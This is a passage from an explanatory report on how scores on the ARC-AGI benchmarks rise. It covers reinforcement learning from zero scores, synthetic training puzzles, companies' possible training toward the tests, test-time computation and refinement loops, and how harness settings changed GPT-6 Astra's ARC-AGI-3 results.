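*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found, in controlled experiments with artificial reasoning tasks, that reinforcement learning extended what a model could do only when the tasks were slightly harder than those it had already learned. On these tasks, pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, rose by up to 42%. There were no such gains on tasks that were already familiar or much too hard. *Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar condition for combining skills. Through reinforcement learning, a model that had seen problems with two linked parts learned to solve problems with three to five, but a model that knew the separate skills and had never seen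 them combined did not improve.

### Training from a score of zero

The useful-group formula applies when each attempt is graded only as right or wrong and the model trains on the original tasks. Changing either condition can give the model a training signal even when its official score is zero.

One way to get the first successes is to give partial credit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on programming problems for which it had never produced a working program. The researchers first rewarded the model for the share of tests each program passed. After this warm-up, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test, but that was enough for training to continue with a reward only for passing every test. The score stayed low for a while and then jumped, ending almost 100 percentage points above the original model's. Partial credit led to the first successes, but on its own it soon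 stopped producing improvements. The result is also hard to reconcile with the view that training never adds abilities.

Easier versions of a task can also provide the first successes. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) collected mathematics problems that a model had not solved in 64 attempts and rewrote them so that the answer took an easier form. The model could then solve some of them, and after training on its correct solutions it also did better on the original versions. Developers can also give the model hints. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each of ten steps right, showing it the first seven raises its pass rate from 0.1% to 12.5%. The developer can shorten the hint as the model improves.

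A developer can also penalise failure directly instead of comparing each attempt with the group's average. This makes wrong answers less likely even when every attempt in a group is wrong, which leaves more probability for answers the model has not tried. When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Their complete method, which focuses mostly on such problems, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three of the competition's 30 problems.

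ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit by scoring each level separately. *Schema* reports that the 25 public games contain 183 levels. In the earlier example of a six-level game, a model with a 47% chance of passing each level completes the whole game only about 1% of the time. If the model were rewarded only for completing the game, about 16% of groups of 16 attempts would be useful. If it were also rewarded for finishing the first level, nearly every group would be useful.

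The score also depends on the number of moves, so two attempts that finish the same level can receive different scores. This means a group of attempts can be useful for training even when all of them succeed. Training on this score could keep improving a model after it has learned to finish the games, up to the cap on each level's score.

Random play sometimes completes a first level, so even very weak players can get started. StochasticGoose, a reinforcement learning system built on an image-processing network, was the best AI entry in the preview of ARC-AGI-3. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 12.58%. This score can't be compared with the scores below 1% that leading language models got at launch, because the preview had different games. It does show that games of this type gave a learning system enough early successes to learn from. Companies can also choose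 their own rewards when they train on similar games, so a model's official score may stay near zero for some time after training has begun to work.

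## How developers train towards a benchmark

Developers can prepare a model for a benchmark without seeing its hidden tasks, by making thousands of similar tasks and training the model on them. Entrants in the ARC Prize contests have done this openly, and the 2025 winners used more than 100,000 puzzles. Much less is public about commercial models. OpenAI acknowledged training o3-preview on public ARC tasks. There is only indirect evidence that Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 were prepared similarly, and OpenAI has revealed very little about how it trained GPT-6 Astra.

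### From a published test to training material

A developer starts with whatever the test's makers have published. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize has released 25 games, recordings of models playing them, and analyses of where the models fail. A developer who reads that models often mistake a new game for a familiar one can make training games in which that mistake causes the model to lose.

The developer then collects or makes similar tasks and attaches a program that checks the answers. For grid puzzles, anyone can download NVIDIA's *Nemotron RL ARC AGI v1* (2026), a reinforcement learning dataset with 10,000 training puzzles. NVIDIA drew them at random from about 66,000, which came from the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the puzzles of the contest team NVARC, and a community collection.

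In one version of the dataset, the model outputs the answer grid, and in the other it writes a short Python function that a program runs on the test input. Either way, the model earns a reward of 1 if every cell is right and 0 otherwise, so no person has to judge the answers. Each puzzle also has a difficulty rating, and NVIDIA classes about half of them as hard. A developer can use the ratings to pick puzzles that a model sometimes solves, which are the ones reinforcement learning can use.

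After training a model, the developer tests it again, looks at the remaining failures and makes more tasks of the kind the model got wrong. NVIDIA keeps 514 public evaluation puzzles out of the training set for such tests.

A model can do much of this work itself. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model invents new tasks and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to the correct ones. The developer can repeat this until the model has practised on millions of tasks. Each round may produce more training data than the last, because a better model solves more of the tasks it invents.

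Grid puzzles are especially easy to make. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, built a collection of 12,000 puzzle rules in 56 hours on 14 ordinary processors, without using a language model. Checking the collection took another 26 hours. Training tasks for programming take far more effort, because someone has to assemble working software and reliable tests for it.

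Games like those in ARC-AGI-3 are harder to make than grid puzzles. The foundation employed a small studio of developers and found that coming up with ideas was often harder than programming them. But training games don't have to meet the foundation's standards. They can resemble each other, and it does little harm if people find some of them too hard. They also take little computing power to run, since the foundation's game engine had to run at 1,000 frames per second or more.

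### Why hidden tasks are not enough

Keeping the test tasks secret protects against contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, where the model could memorise them. Developers can still train a model on the same kind of task, just as students can practise on past papers without having seen this year's exam.

How well this works depends on how many of the possible tasks the practice covers. Suppose every hidden puzzle combines two of 50 basic ideas, such as symmetry or counting. There are 1,225 such pairs, so a developer who makes 100,000 random puzzles will cover each pair about 80 times. If every puzzle combines four ideas, there are about 230,000 combinations, and 100,000 puzzles have only a one in three chance of including any given combination. With a million puzzles, the chance is about 99%. Real puzzles don't divide so neatly into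 basic ideas, but the example suggests why the more complex tasks of ARC-AGI-2 would require more practice material without making practice useless.

Practice on tasks similar to the benchmark's is also hard to detect. The usual check for contamination compares a model's scores on public and hidden tasks, because a model that has memorised the public ones will do worse on the hidden ones. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the company Poetiq found such a drop for many language models. But practice on similar tasks raises both scores, so the gap can be small even if a developer has trained heavily for the test.

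ARC-AGI-2 has roughly ten public tasks for each hidden one, and the foundation meant the public training tasks to serve as practice. In ARC-AGI-3, the hidden games outnumber the public ones, which only demonstrate the format. The foundation also tried to make every game different from the others. It checked whether one program could solve two games with less than half the code that two separate programs would need, which would probably mean the games were too similar.

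These measures make copying the public games less useful, but a developer can still train a model on other games that have small grids, a few keys and an unstated goal. Such training could teach a model to explore, guess the goal and plan. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and wants to discount it on its official leaderboard. It can enforce this for the harness, which it controls, but it depends on what companies choose to disclose about training.

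### How researchers make synthetic ARC tasks

Synthetic tasks are new tasks that a program or model generates to resemble those in a benchmark. Michael Hodel's RE-ARC (2024) contains a hand-written program for each of the 400 training tasks in ARC-AGI-1. For a task in which a red object moves until it touches a blue one, the program would draw objects with varied shapes and positions and compute the correct output. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) notes that this gives an unlimited supply of examples. However, the examples add no new rules to the original 400.

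In the BARC project, Wen-Ding Li and colleagues (2024) used a language model to generate new rules. *GIFARC* (2025) explains that Li's team started from 160 Python programs that solve ARC tasks and had GPT-4 write variations, producing 400,000 training examples. They trained one model to write a program for each puzzle and another to output the answer grid directly.

NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA employees, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, won the 2025 contest. They had language models write puzzle descriptions and the code to produce the grids. NVARC has published about 103,000 of these synthetic puzzles. According to Nguyen and Trinh, the team trained its model on 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, or about 31 per puzzle. Rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours gives another sample with the same rule.

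| Collection | Origin of the rules | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| RE-ARC | 400 existing ARC-AGI-1 tasks, programmed by hand | Unlimited examples of 400 rules |
| BARC | Variations by GPT-4 on 160 programs | 400,000 examples |
| NVARC | Puzzles and code written by language models | 104,539 puzzles, about 90% synthetic; 3.26 million samples |
| Nguyen and Trinh | Automatic search through combinations of grid operations | 12,000 rules, 95,993 tasks |

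The number of puzzles may overstate the number of different rules. Nguyen and Trinh found no sign that the makers of BARC or NVARC had checked whether any two of their programs did the same thing, or whether each puzzle's example pairs were enough to determine its rule. For the second batch of rules in their own collection, Nguyen and Trinh considered nearly 90,000 candidate programs. No two had the same code, but more than a third behaved like a program already accepted.

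NVARC's model is small for a language model, with four billion parameters. The team cut its vocabulary to 16 symbols, including the ten colours and a few markers, so it can only read and write grids. It scored 24% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. NVIDIA says this beat far larger and more expensive models, though commercial models soon overtook it. The result at least shows how much a small, specialised model can gain from practice on one kind of task.

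### How much the extra tasks helped

It is unclear how much the synthetic puzzles contributed to the 24% score. NVARC also improved the ARChitects' winning method from 2024, including its test-time training, and added a small network of a different design. The published comparisons don't include a version of NVARC's model trained without the synthetic puzzles.

On ARC-AGI-1, synthetic tasks alone were not enough. *ARC Prize 2024* reports that the leading language-model systems that output grids directly all relied on test-time training, and that no such system scored above 11% without it. RE-ARC and the 400,000 BARC examples were already available. The report also says that successful test-time training depended heavily on having more ARC-like data beforehand, so synthetic tasks and test-time training seem to work best together.

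*Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) isolated the effect of the data by training the same network in the same way on different synthetic tasks. The network solved 28.5% of ARC-AGI-2 within two tries after training on RE-ARC, whose rules come from ARC-AGI-1. It did clearly better after training on synthetic variants of ARC-AGI-2's own 1,000 training tasks, and no other change the paper tested mattered as much.

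Nguyen and Trinh got a less encouraging result when they continued to train NVARC's finished model. The original averaged 29.0% on the semi-private tasks. Further training on public ARC tasks written by people raised the average to 31.7%, a gain of about three tasks out of 120. When they added all 95,993 of their synthetic tasks to the training, the score fell to 28.6%. The synthetic tasks clearly didn't help, but it is uncertain whether those tasks did harm, because the same setup can vary by about two points from run to run.

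The model learned to solve the synthetic tasks but didn't get better at real ones, probably because the synthetic tasks didn't look enough like ARC. In the public evaluation tasks, the output grid has the same shape as the input in 70% of pairs, compared with only 10% in the synthetic ones. Every synthetic input also has a strip of colours along its border that shows what each colour stands for. A model can learn to read this strip once and rely on it, but real ARC tasks have nothing so consistent.

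The network in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* was small and had much to learn, whereas NVARC's model had already trained on millions of samples. The results of both experiments still suggest that the training tasks' resemblance to the test matters more than their number. That is a reason to doubt that anyone can saturate a benchmark simply by generating puzzles in bulk. It also means that a developer who can study the public tasks closely has an advantage.

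Nguyen and Trinh also trained Qwen3.8-27B, a freely available reasoning model, on 1,036 of its own solutions that had led to correct answers. Its score under contest conditions rose from 26.8% to 44.0%, but most of the gain came from changes to how they ran the model. ARC Prize had measured 42.4% for the original model without a time limit, so the training probably added little. The experiment can't show what a large company could achieve with a thousand times as many solutions.

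### What companies have disclosed about their models

The clearest disclosure concerns o3-preview, which ARC Prize reported in December 2024 had been trained on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 of the 400 tasks. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training. OpenAI later told ARC Prize that it had not trained the o3 it released in April 2025 on ARC data. The released model scored much lower than the preview, but it also used less compute, so the drop can't be attributed to the lack of ARC training alone. OpenAI did not say how many synthetic tasks, if any, it used to train either model.

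In its written reasoning on one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC's public materials use for those numbers. ARC Prize gives models the grids as numbers and doesn't mention ARC or any colours. Assigning ten colours to ten numbers at random would get both right about once in 90 attempts. ARC Prize concludes that ARC data must be well represented in the model.

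That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Google trained the model for the test. The public tasks have been online since 2019, and many papers and programs use the same colours, so a model could learn the colour code from ordinary training text. ARC Prize (2025) believes that ARC-like training data helped leading models on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, but can't tell how much it helped or whether companies intended it to.

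The argument that Anthropic trained Opus 5 towards ARC-AGI-3 rests mainly on timing. The model quadrupled the best score four months after the benchmark came out. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, and suggests that the company could have used reinforcement learning on similar puzzles, with people labelling useful moves and mistakes. Anthropic has not explained the gain or confirmed such training.

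The timing is weaker evidence than it appears. An early version of ARC-AGI-3 was already public in the summer of 2025, so companies could have studied the format before they released the models that scored below 1% in March 2026. But the full set of public games and the scoring rules only appeared in March, and it takes time to build training games.

Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of puzzle games, found a much smaller improvement on it and considers the pattern consistent with training on similar games. He acknowledges that he can't tell from his results what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Targeted training is therefore plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it.

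OpenAI has disclosed even less about Astra's training tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the training run was the company's largest, used more than 100,000 graphics processors, and was the first in which other models played a significant part in supervision. Neither describes the tasks in enough detail to tell whether any resembled ARC.

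OpenAI said in a footnote to its announcement that its changes to two harness settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". This doesn't rule out training on similar games. ARC Prize analysed how Astra played, including the compact notation it invented for its notes, but did not discuss Astra's training data. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed by the results but disappointed that so little is known about how the system works.

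The Decoder's 2025 article stated as fact that AI laboratories were tuning their systems to ARC's particular logic. The only direct evidence for this so far is the o3-preview disclosure, which covers a few hundred tasks that the benchmark's makers had published for training.

### Publicity and money

Companies have a reason to want high scores, because once rivals publish results on the same test, a company that does poorly has to explain why or leave the test out. In 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all reported ARC-AGI results in their model cards, the documents that describe a new model and its test results. ARC Prize acknowledges the common criticism that this competition tempts companies to train for tests as a form of marketing.

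The launch of Astra shows how valuable such a result can be. OpenAI gave the ARC-AGI-3 score in the second paragraph of its announcement, followed by praise from Kamradt. In its results table, OpenAI put Astra's 99.9%, from the more generous harness, next to 30.2% for Opus 5 and mentioned the different settings only in a footnote.

Prize money is a less convincing motive for these companies because the contest rules exclude the large commercial models. The Decoder does list the ARC Prize's million-dollar purse among the incentives, and the 2026 contest offers $2 million for ARC-AGI-3. The money matters more to small teams, though the sums they win can be modest. NVARC received $25,000 for first place in 2025.

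Companies spend far more on training tasks in general. The Information reported in September 2025 that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on training environments. These are simulated workplaces or games in which a model can practise and a program can check the outcome. TechCrunch reported a growing market for them that month. Surge, an established supplier of training data, had set up a team to build environments, and the start-up Mechanize was offering engineers $500,000 salaries to build them.

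Most of the environments in these reports imitated software and office work, and neither report shows that a company bought ARC-like games. But both show that the largest developers had the money and suppliers to turn almost any checkable task into training material. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that investment will decide which kinds of work AI systems learn next, starting with work where the data and checkers are affordable and the results pay for them. Grid puzzles have little commercial value, but they are so cheap to make that publicity alone could justify the cost.

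These incentives probably become stronger after the first gains. A company has little reason to advertise a score of 0.5%. At 10% or 20%, the score can distinguish its model from rivals, and reinforcement learning on such tasks is also more efficient. Progress may also have led companies to target the test, since they started reporting ARC-AGI scores only after reasoning models had improved on it. The order of events can't show how much of the later rise came from targeted training.

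### Whether such training is fair

The first two versions of ARC-AGI were designed to let developers train on the public tasks. ARC Prize says these tasks are meant to demonstrate the format and let a system learn the basic concepts, such as objects and symmetry, that the hidden tasks require. OpenAI therefore did nothing improper by training o3-preview on them. The contest also allowed synthetic tasks, and ARC Prize gave first place to a team that relied on them heavily.

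A student who practises geometry problems gets better at geometry, and nobody calls this cheating as long as the exam contains new problems. Similarly, a model that solves hidden puzzles after practising on others has learned something it can apply to new ones. ARC Prize regards the ability of reasoning models to adapt to somewhat unfamiliar tasks as real progress.

The comparison is weaker for the amount of practice. At the average human speed of about three to five minutes per ARC-AGI-2 task, NVARC's 104,539 puzzles would take a person roughly two to four years of full-time work. The people who set the human baselines had no such preparation. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, the same score indicates less intelligence when it follows more practice. The practice therefore matters when comparing a model's intelligence with a person's, but not when testing only whether the model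 can solve the puzzles.

The foundation published 25 ARC-AGI-3 games as a demonstration and wants the official scores to come from systems that nobody has specially prepared, so the argument that the tasks were issued for training doesn't apply here either. If a company trained on thousands of similar games, its score would no longer measure what the foundation set out to measure, even though the company had not seen the hidden games.

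Ning is more optimistic about where such training leads. He expects developers to concentrate first on ARC-AGI-3, because it is the most prominent test of its kind, and then to add more unusual cases until models can handle a wider range of problems. He compares this with programming, where developers first saturated simple tests such as HumanEval, then moved on to regularly updated competitions, and eventually built systems that do useful work. But in programming, customers were willing to pay for each improvement. Developers may have less reason to keep training a model on a wider range of abstract games once it scores 100% on the best-known test.

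## How test-time computation and the test setup raise scores

Developers can also raise a benchmark score without training a new model, by letting an existing model reason for longer, giving it many attempts, or adjusting its weights to the puzzle it is about to solve. These methods have added 12 to 24 points on ARC-AGI, usually at a much higher cost per task. Changing the harness can raise scores even more. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, and that run also cost less.

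| Method | Test | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning, Gemini 3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 75% at $0.49 per task | 87.5% at about $44 |
| 172 times as much computing, o3-preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% at about $200 | 87.5% at over $1,000 |
| Test-time training, small language model | 80 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks | 5% | 29% |
| Refinement loop, Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% at $0.81 | 54% at $31 |
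| Many candidates and judges, Johan Land | ARC-AGI-2 | 54.2% (best single model) | 72.9% at $38.99 |

### Longer reasoning and repeated sampling

The longer a reasoning model works on a puzzle in writing, the more ideas it can try and the more of its mistakes it can detect. The length of this reasoning can vary greatly. On one puzzle that both versions of Google's model solved, ARC Prize counted 96 reasoning tokens (tokens are the word fragments in which models write) from Gemini 3 Pro and 138,000 from Gemini 3 Deep Think.

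The extra reasoning didn't help on that puzzle, but it raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 as a whole. The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) gives 75% for Gemini 3 Pro at $0.49 per task and 87.5% for Deep Think at a presumed $44. Deep Think made half as many errors at about ninety times the cost per task.

Repeated sampling means running the model many times on the same puzzle and choosing the most common answers. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 now accept two answers per test grid, so the correct grid only has to be among the two most common. Suppose a model produces the correct grid in 30% of its attempts, one particular wrong grid in 45%, and a different wrong grid each time in the rest. With two attempts, it has a 51% chance of being right at least once. With a hundred attempts, the correct grid will almost certainly be the second most common answer and earn credit. But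 if the model produces two wrong grids more often than the correct one, more attempts make failure almost certain.

OpenAI's o3-preview used both methods. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked the testers to set a number of samples and a reasoning effort. Chollet announced that the model scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute (quoted in Willison, 2024). Each doubling of compute therefore added only about 1.6 points on average.

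A higher price does not guarantee a better score. On ARC-AGI-1, o3-pro cost eight times as much per task as o3 at its high setting but scored slightly lower, at 59.3% versus 60.8%. Still, ARC Prize found that accuracy generally rises and efficiency falls as developers add more of these techniques. Because developers can raise accuracy by spending more, ARC Prize wants every published score to include the cost.

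### Test-time training

Test-time training changes the model itself, but only for one puzzle at a time. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) studied the method systematically on ARC-AGI-1 in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. They trace the idea to work on local learning from 1992, and ARC contestants had already used it before their study. In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), Cole and Osman credit it with helping them win a 2023 ARC contest.

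Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs. The procedure hides the output of one pair and asks the model to infer it from the other two. Doing this for each pair in turn gives three small practice puzzles, all with the same rule as the real one. Flipping the grids, rotating them or swapping their colours gives many more, and Akyürek and colleagues used up to 250 per task. If $d_j$ is the practice puzzle that hides pair $j$, and $t$ is one of the flips, rotations or colour swaps, training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the total error small:

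$$\min_\theta \sum_t \sum_j \mathcal{L}\big(t(d_j);\theta\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model predicts the grids in a practice puzzle. To save computing, the procedure trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The model then solves the real puzzle in several orientations, a program converts the answers back to the original orientation, and a vote selects two of them. The procedure discards the additional weights before the next puzzle.

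On 80 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, this raised the score of a model with one billion parameters from 5% to 29%. The model had already been trained on other ARC-like puzzles, and without that training it solved none of the 80. These percentages may be numbers of tasks. Akyürek and colleagues report that leaving out the flips, rotations and colour swaps reduced the number of solved tasks by 16, or 55%, which fits 29 solved tasks but not 29% of 80. If 29 is the number of tasks solved, the accuracy was about 36%. A model with eight billion parameters reached 53.0% on the full public set, and 61.9% when combined with program search.

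Much of the gain came from turning the examples into practice puzzles. When Akyürek and colleagues instead trained the model on each example pair separately, it solved 11 fewer tasks. When they used one set of additional weights for all the puzzles instead of a new set for each, it solved seven fewer. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied language tasks, the whole method raised the score only from 50.5% to 57.8%.

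Test-time training can be cheap. NVARC scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 partly by using this method, at a cost of about 20 cents per task. CompressARC, which trains only at test time, takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card, according to ARC Prize.

In *ARC Prize 2024*, the organisers expected test-time training to become the main way for language models to handle unfamiliar tasks. By June 2025, however, every major AI company had adopted longer reasoning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and also works on questions that come without solved examples.

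### Refinement loops and judges

In a refinement loop, the model proposes a rule, often as a short program, and the loop tests it by applying it to the example inputs. If an output is wrong, the loop returns the error to the model, which revises the rule. This continues until the rule reproduces every example or the budget runs out. One 2025 entrant, Jeremy Berman, had models revise instructions in plain English instead of computer code.

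The company Poetiq built a loop of this kind around Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize measured a gain of 23 points on ARC-AGI-2, at 38 times the cost. Poetiq reported a similar final score, at about $60 per task, with Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 37.6% without the loop. The loop raised both models' scores substantially, so it did more than correct a weakness specific to Gemini.

A rule that reproduces all the examples can still be wrong, because several rules may fit three or four pairs. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) therefore concentrated on choosing between candidate answers. Johan Land, an independent researcher, had several commercial models attempt each puzzle up to 29 times, working from text, images or program code. If the early attempts agreed, his system stopped there. Otherwise, three judge models each read all the candidates' reasoning together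 and named a first choice, worth two points, and a second choice, worth one. The system submitted the two grids with the most points.

The system scored 72.9% on the semi-private set for $38.99 per task. The best single model at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%. (Land also lists Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0%, but this appears to be Poetiq's result with the refinement loop.) On the public tasks, the judges found seven more correct answers than a majority vote would have. Generating candidates accounted for most of the cost there, and the judges for only 13%. The judges can't help when every candidate is wrong, as happened on one puzzle with objects that look like spaceships, where all 29 attempts failed.

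Land also reports that asking models to revise their answers made his results worse, because the revised attempts stayed close to the first idea. Poetiq's revision loop raised scores over a single run of one model, but Land's system already had many independent attempts to choose from, and revising them made them more alike.

In December 2025, ARC Prize predicted that AI companies would build such loops into their own systems. In February 2026, later in the month that Land's paper appeared, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% without any outside system of candidates and judges. It is unclear whether the model runs a similar loop internally.

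### How the price of a score falls

The first high score on ARC-AGI-1 was very expensive, but the price fell quickly.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview | 75.7% | $200 |
| June 2025 | o3, high effort | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| Early 2026 | Land's system | 94.5% | $11.40 |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

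The price of scoring about 75% fell by a factor of 400 in eleven months. The best score in the table at about fifty cents per task rose from 60.8% in mid-2025 to 98% in 2026, a result ARC Prize verified for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much cheaper models could reach scores in late 2025 that had required heavy spending in December 2024.

The $200 figure is uncertain. The semi-private set has 100 tasks, so a full run at that price would cost $20,000, but Chollet said the run stayed within $10,000. Even if the run cost $100 per task, the price would have fallen about 200-fold. ARC Prize also calculates costs from retail prices, so some of the fall may reflect companies' pricing decisions.

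Part of the fall in price probably came from reinforcement learning, because a model that solves puzzles more reliably needs fewer attempts. Models have also become cheaper to run, but the published prices don't show how much each change contributed.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 were still expensive in September 2026. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

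### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI found two causes in the official harness. One was that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again before every move.

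The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. An ARC-AGI-3 grid has 4,096 cells, so if the harness writes out every cell, the conversation holds at most about 42 grids. Some games take hundreds of moves, and after that many, the conversation no longer included what the model had learned at the start.

OpenAI ran the 25 public games again with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old messages instead of deleting them. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

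The experiment nearly tripled the score, as OpenAI claims in its title. Press reports made the increase look almost fivefold. The Decoder, for example, compared the 38.3% with the official 7.8%, which comes from the semi-private games. It also reported that Sol had beaten Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, another semi-private score.

Sol's scores on the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, allow a rough conversion between the two sets. If the new settings had helped equally on both, 38.3% on the public games would correspond to between 22% and 26% on the semi-private ones, below Opus 5's score. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge also describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's own documents are inconsistent on this, and one model's scores on 25 games aren't enough to settle it.

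The comparison with Opus 5 may have been unfair to OpenAI in another way. According to The Decoder, people disagreed over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

### What each harness preserves

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize published the score and total cost at every level of reasoning effort:

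| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

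The well-known 99.9% score comes from the high setting, not the maximum one. The difference between 98.6% and 99.9% is less than one game out of 55. ARC Prize also runs each setting only once, so the order of the top scores in that column means little.

On ARC-AGI-3, raising the reasoning effort often lowered the total cost, and with the Provider Adapter it did so at every step. A model that has worked out a game probably needs fewer moves, and every move requires another paid request. Among the runs that solved a game with both harnesses, those with the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and were more than three times as fast.

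As TNW points out, Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning turned off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain at that setting may come from keeping a better record of the game. Astra also scored twice as high on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little, which is harder to explain. Chance alone seems unlikely to produce that gap of 18 points, or about ten games.

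TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 also finished every level with another harness, built by NVIDIA. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running AI models, claims a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 with its general-purpose harness. These results probably come from the public games, since outside developers generally can't test on the hidden ones. Still, they suggest that Opus 5's official score of 30.2% reflected the test setup as much as the model.

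### The dispute over which score should count

ARC Prize originally allowed only its own minimal harness. According to The Decoder, the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the engineers who build software around it. It had also seen a hand-built harness fail completely on an unfamiliar game. A shared harness also lets it compare models from different companies under the same conditions. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes.

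OpenAI argues that a test should run a model the way its customers do. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a long task, and ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex keep it too. A harness that removes this reasoning tests the model under conditions it was not trained for.

Chollet agreed with much of this argument in his July reply. He ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that a company offers to all its users and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but he could accept that "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported." ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses separately.

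The Standard harness favours models that are good at writing notes over models that rely on private reasoning. It also differs more from the human tests than the Provider Adapter does, because the human testers had no notepad but remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for judging whether an AI system can learn these games as efficiently as a person. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, since a difference in scores on the Provider Adapter could come from a better memory feature instead of a better model.

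With the Standard harness, anyone can read the notes that Astra carried from one move to the next. They contain compact descriptions of the rules and lists of planned moves, which are evidence that the model had understood the game. With the Provider Adapter, even the testers can't see some of what the model carries forward.

### How the choice moves the date of saturation

The frontier score on ARC-AGI-3 passed 90% on 2 September 2026 with the Provider Adapter, but has not yet done so with the Standard harness. Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, was already capable of a near-perfect score if results from any harness and on the public games are counted, although nobody had demonstrated it by then.

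ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending on the semi-private set at $10,000 per run, but the cheapest of Astra's twelve runs cost $17,332. If ARC Prize had enforced its limit, there would have been no official score above 90% on that date with either harness.

On ARC-AGI-1, the dates shift by about a year depending on the budget. The frontier score reached 75% in December 2024 at $200 per task, but the first 75% score in the price table for less than a dollar is from November 2025. If systems that combine several models count, Land's 94.5% puts the frontier score above 90% by early February 2026, four months before Claude Fable 5.

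Refinement loops and judges outside the model made less difference on ARC-AGI-2. Poetiq reached 54% in December 2025, and by early February a single model had matched that score without a refinement loop. Land's record of 72.9% lasted less than a month. The date when scores began to climb also depends on the test settings. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, but in June ARC Prize listed it at 6.5% with high effort, when Claude Opus 4 led with 8.6%. The frontier score had therefore passed 5% by June 2025, which narrows the range for the crossing time from 8–14 months to 13–14 months.

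## Whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar tasks

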